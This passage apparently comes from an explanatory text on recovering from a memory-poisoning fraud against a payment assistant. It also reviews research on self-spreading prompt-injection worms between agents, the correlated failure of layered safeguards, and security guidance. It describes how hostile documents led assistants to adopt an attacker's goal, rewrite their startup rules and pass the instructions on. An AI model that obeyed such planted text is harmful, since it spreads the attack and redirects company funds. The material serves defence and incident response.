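Someone should call the bank at once, because the chance of recovering the money shrinks quickly. Meanwhile, the administrator stops everything that could spread the number or send more money. She makes memory read-only, halts the import and training jobs, and disables the assistant's payment tool, so clerks have to prepare payments by hand. Before changing any content, she copies the logs and the current state of each component as evidence.

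Next she finds the entry point by working backwards from the payment. The account came from the register, where a clerk had changed it after ringing 7781. She sees in the session log that this phone number came from a memory summary, and she uses the summary's record to trace it to the email of 3 March.

She then works forwards from that email and lists everything derived from it. This step depends on good records more than the others do, because the report doesn't mention the email. She should also look for copies outside the company, such as a report that someone sent to an auditor.

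| Component | What the fraud changed | How she restores it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The false note, a summary and a task record | Removes them and restores the notes they replaced |
| Supplier register | Northgate's account | Restores the account ending in 4417 |
| Retrieval store | The report, with its passages and vectors | Removes them and has the report rewritten |
| Training data | Logs of the sessions on 24 and 26 March | Drops them, or returns to an earlier checkpoint if training has run |
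| Mailbox | The fraudster's emails | Moves them where the assistant cannot read them |
| Prompt template and tool definitions | Nothing | Confirms this by comparing hashes |

The restored components have to be consistent with one another. If she repaired memory but forgot the register, the assistant would have Northgate's real telephone number but still draft the next payment to the thief. Returning every component to its state on 2 March would also make them consistent, but it would discard a month of legitimate changes.

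Marking the false note as revoked may not take it out of use. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* loaded five memory systems with an outdated policy and its replacement, then asked ordinary questions. In one of the nine scenarios, the outdated policy let a single operator transfer up to $1 million. No system enforced revocation in every case. Some never recorded it, and another recorded it but did not show the application which policy was outdated. Two systems returned both policies, one of them only after the researchers changed a setting. Those two systems always ranked the outdated policy higher, and agents using them took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials.

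To test the repair, the administrator searches every component for 7781. She then runs a copy of the assistant with memory writes switched on and asks it for Northgate's number, its bank details and a draft payment. She does this over several sessions, because a single session could look clean even if the assistant was about to copy the number from a document back into memory. She also checks that other suppliers' details are intact.

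She reopens the assistant in stages. It can first answer questions, then save notes with a clerk approving each one, and then draft payments. Fine-tuning comes last because a mistake there is the hardest to undo.

### What happens if she restores only memory

Suppose the administrator stops after repairing memory and the register. Suppose also that the memory gateway, the program that checks proposed notes, lets company documents update notes without a clerk's approval because staff write most of those documents.

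| Date | Event | 7781 in memory? | 7781 in retrieval store? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | The assistant saves its report | Yes | Yes |
| 31 March | The administrator rolls back memory | No | Yes |
| 2 April | A clerk asks for Northgate's contacts, the search returns the report, and the assistant saves the number | Yes | Yes |

The new note is harder to recognise than the original because its recorded source is now a company report. Blocking the fraudster's address has no effect on it, and the next change of bank details could go wrong in the same way.

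In *MemPoison*, deleting the planted notes from the memory store and searching again restored clean behaviour in over 90 per cent of poisoned cases, but deletion removes only the copies that someone has found. In the *memorywire* recovery test, deletion by source did best, while detectors that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036 out of 1. Such detectors would probably miss a plausible telephone number, and deletion by source would miss the report too, because the company trusts its own assistant.

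### Spread between assistants

A report can also carry false content to other people's assistants. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested this in 36 simulated workflows of 3 to 12 people, where each person had an OpenClaw assistant with a private memory. The assistants read and wrote documents that their users exchanged, such as reports and handover notes, but could not message one another.

Each run began with one hostile document that told the assistant to remember the attacker's goal and to pass every document it later wrote through an outside service. The service inserted a copy of the instructions into each one. The researchers refined the wording separately for each model and then tested it on workflows and goals they had not used before.

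| Model | Assistants that adopted the goal | Runs that reached a second assistant in a chain | Runs that reached a fourth | Clean assistants that adopted it after reading an infected document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% | 76% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% | 100% |

In larger simulations, with 30 assistants and three hostile documents, the attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90 per cent of those running GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek. One document kept infecting readers for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections in its run, either directly or through other assistants. *Share-Borne AI Virus* concludes that resetting an assistant's memory does not end an outbreak, because the next infected document can reinfect the assistant.

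The attacks were expensive to develop. Developing them for GPT-5.6 Luna took 4,002 jobs, and the researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. A list of permitted outside addresses would also block the service that renewed the instructions. Without that service, assistants tend to reword or drop parts of the attack as they copy it. The fraudster's telephone number is much easier to copy intact, but it spreads only when a task calls for Northgate's details.

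A classifier that looked for instructions from someone other than the user flagged every infected memory from the main attack, but also wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless notes that resembled instructions. It would be unlikely to flag a bare number, which contains no instruction. Screening the most widely read documents first may be more useful in that case, since the most infectious 20 per cent of infected assistants caused 69 per cent of the transmissions.

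*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that share chat channels. The attack made an OpenClaw agent copy hostile instructions into the file of standing rules it loads each time it starts, run a command, and pass the instructions on. All three stages succeeded in 63 per cent of 2,250 trials, and the success rate ranged from 40 to 84 per cent across five models.

They also tested OpenClaw's own controls. Restricting which commands the agent could run reduced execution to zero, but agents still saved the instructions in 75 per cent of trials and passed them on in 70 per cent. Such an agent would look safe to an operator who watched only for harmful commands. A sandbox, here a temporary container whose file changes disappear when the session ends, reduced all three to zero. It would also discard changes the operator wanted to keep, so a company that relies on memory would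 need a separate, checked way to save notes.

In a mathematical model from the same paper, cleaning up infected agents without closing the route was much less effective. With 40,000 agents, each in contact with five others per round, removing half the infections every round still left 37 to 58 per cent of agents infected. The model assumes that every agent has the same number of contacts. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread in real channels, where people may notice and intervene.

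*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* cites earlier simulations in which an attack spread through random pairwise chats among up to a million agents. The survey also describes agents that passed on goals through shared files after researchers disabled their memory interface. In research cited by *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), defences that reduced the spread could also make agents worse at working together.

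### How much do three layers add?

Suppose a company has three checks, and each misses 30 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7 per cent.

If the same attacks defeat all three, the share is 30 per cent, and the second and third checks add nothing. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula for the cases in between. For two checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂, applied to the same input, the joint miss rate is

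p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. With two checks that each miss 30 per cent, a correlation of 0 gives 9 per cent and a correlation of 1 gives 30 per cent. At 0.43, the result is 0.09 + 0.43 × 0.21, or about 18 per cent, twice the figure for independent checks.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks on 1,119 proposed agent actions, 560 of which should have been blocked. The median correlation between pairs of language models acting as judges was 0.43 when sending a case to a person counted as a miss. When such cases counted as caught, two judges that each missed 10.5 per cent of the harmful actions both missed the same 5.2 per cent, compared with the 1.1 per cent expected if their errors were independent. A set of 174 fixed rules missed 13.4 per cent, but the rules and one judge both missed only 1.3 per cent, close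 to the 1.4 per cent expected from independent checks.

Improving one check may not improve the whole set. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rules on their own missed a fifth fewer harmful actions, but they caught no more of the ones that three judges had missed. The tests included no attacker who adapted to the checks, and even without one, the rules missed 52.9 per cent of one outside set of actions.

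Alotaibi and Ahmed used adaptive attacks to test seven safeguards meant to stop a small model from producing harmful content. One classifier reduced the attack's success rate from 74 to 3 per cent, the next best safeguard reduced it only to 65 per cent, and the other five made no clear difference. A different attack got past the classifier 19 per cent of the time. False alarms can also add up when safeguards are combined. The full set refused 83 per cent of harmless requests, compared with the 60 per cent the researchers would have expected from tests of each safeguard alone.

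The payment company's checks depended on each other. The clerk's phone call used a number stored in memory, so when the memory check failed, the call failed too. The training filter relied on the register that the clerk had changed after that call. A call to the number on one of Northgate's old invoices would have been an independent check, because the fraudster could not have changed that number by email.

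### Limits on the whole system

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) limits what an agent can do even if every check on its input fails. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should not work without supervision, such as human approval, if it has to do all three of these in one session: process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or data, and change anything or communicate outside.

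The payment assistant could give up any of the three, but each option has a drawback. If it read emails only from approved suppliers, it could not process a new supplier's first invoice, and it would still read emails from a thief who had broken into Northgate's mailbox. Without access to the register and past payments, it could hardly do its job. The third option is to have a person approve changes, as the company already does for payments. But saving a note and filing a report are also changes, and nobody reviewed the report.

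Memory also makes it harder to judge, session by session, whether the agent has processed untrusted input. The session that wrote the report on 26 March appeared to have processed none because it opened no emails, but it loaded a note containing a number from a stranger's email. The company should count such a note as untrusted input in every session that loads it, unless someone has verified it independently. Many more sessions would then need supervision.

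Supervision takes time, and people may stop doing it. Zhang and colleagues cite an OpenClaw operator who spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and then weakened the approval setting. A Sophos author writes in SC Media that trials of agents have failed because the agents were too restricted to be useful. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm warnings blindly, and that approval fits badly with agents that work in the background.

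The company can require confirmation only for actions it can't undo, such as releasing money or sending data outside the company, and rely on rollback for the rest. A delay can help when confirmation fails, as the clerk's call to 7781 did. If the company had held the first payment to any changed account for eight days, Northgate's complaint on 31 March would have arrived before the money left. But every honest supplier that changed banks would also have one payment delayed by eight days.

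### Official guidance, and who follows it

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by one of the leaders of the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, a list of risks, includes an example much like the payment company's. A poisoned memory entry influences an assistant's check of a supplier payment against policy requirements. The assistant tells a finance employee that it has verified the requirements and the payment is safe, and the employee approves a fraudulent payment. The presentation recommends validating content before it enters memory, approving sensitive actions one by one, separating agents to limit damage, and logging the origin of everything.

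MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques attackers use against AI systems. It can help the company describe the incident and look for related attacks. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems.

NIST is adapting SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls, to AI through a series of overlays. NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls and guidance tailored from a general baseline. The overlays for single agents and for groups of agents were still proposals in October 2026, according to *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*. NIST had released a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI. It had also renamed the project, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies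 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

| Guidance | What the company can use it for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications | Choosing controls against common risks to agents | No, it is professional advice |
| MITRE ATLAS | Identifying attack techniques and planning tests | No, it is a reference work |
| NIST overlays | Selecting detailed controls, once the agent overlays exist | Not for a private company, though US federal agencies must apply SP 800-53 to their own systems |
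| ETSI EN 304 223 | Checking its security against a common baseline | Only where a law or contract requires it |

There is little evidence of adoption. Sotiropoulos lists NIST, Airbus and JPMorgan among the organisations OWASP consulted, but being consulted does not show that they follow the advice.

In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected publicly indexed OpenClaw configuration files from GitHub. None of the 36 backups of configurations people had used, or the 14 active deployments, enabled command restrictions or the sandbox. Yet 29 of the 36 backups required authentication to reach the agent, so many operators had thought about security. Authentication does not stop a hostile message that arrives in a session the user has already opened. The sample is small, and companies with stricter settings may be less likely to publish them. Defaults probably matter too, since SC Media reports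 that users must turn on the sandbox themselves in both OpenClaw and Claude Code.
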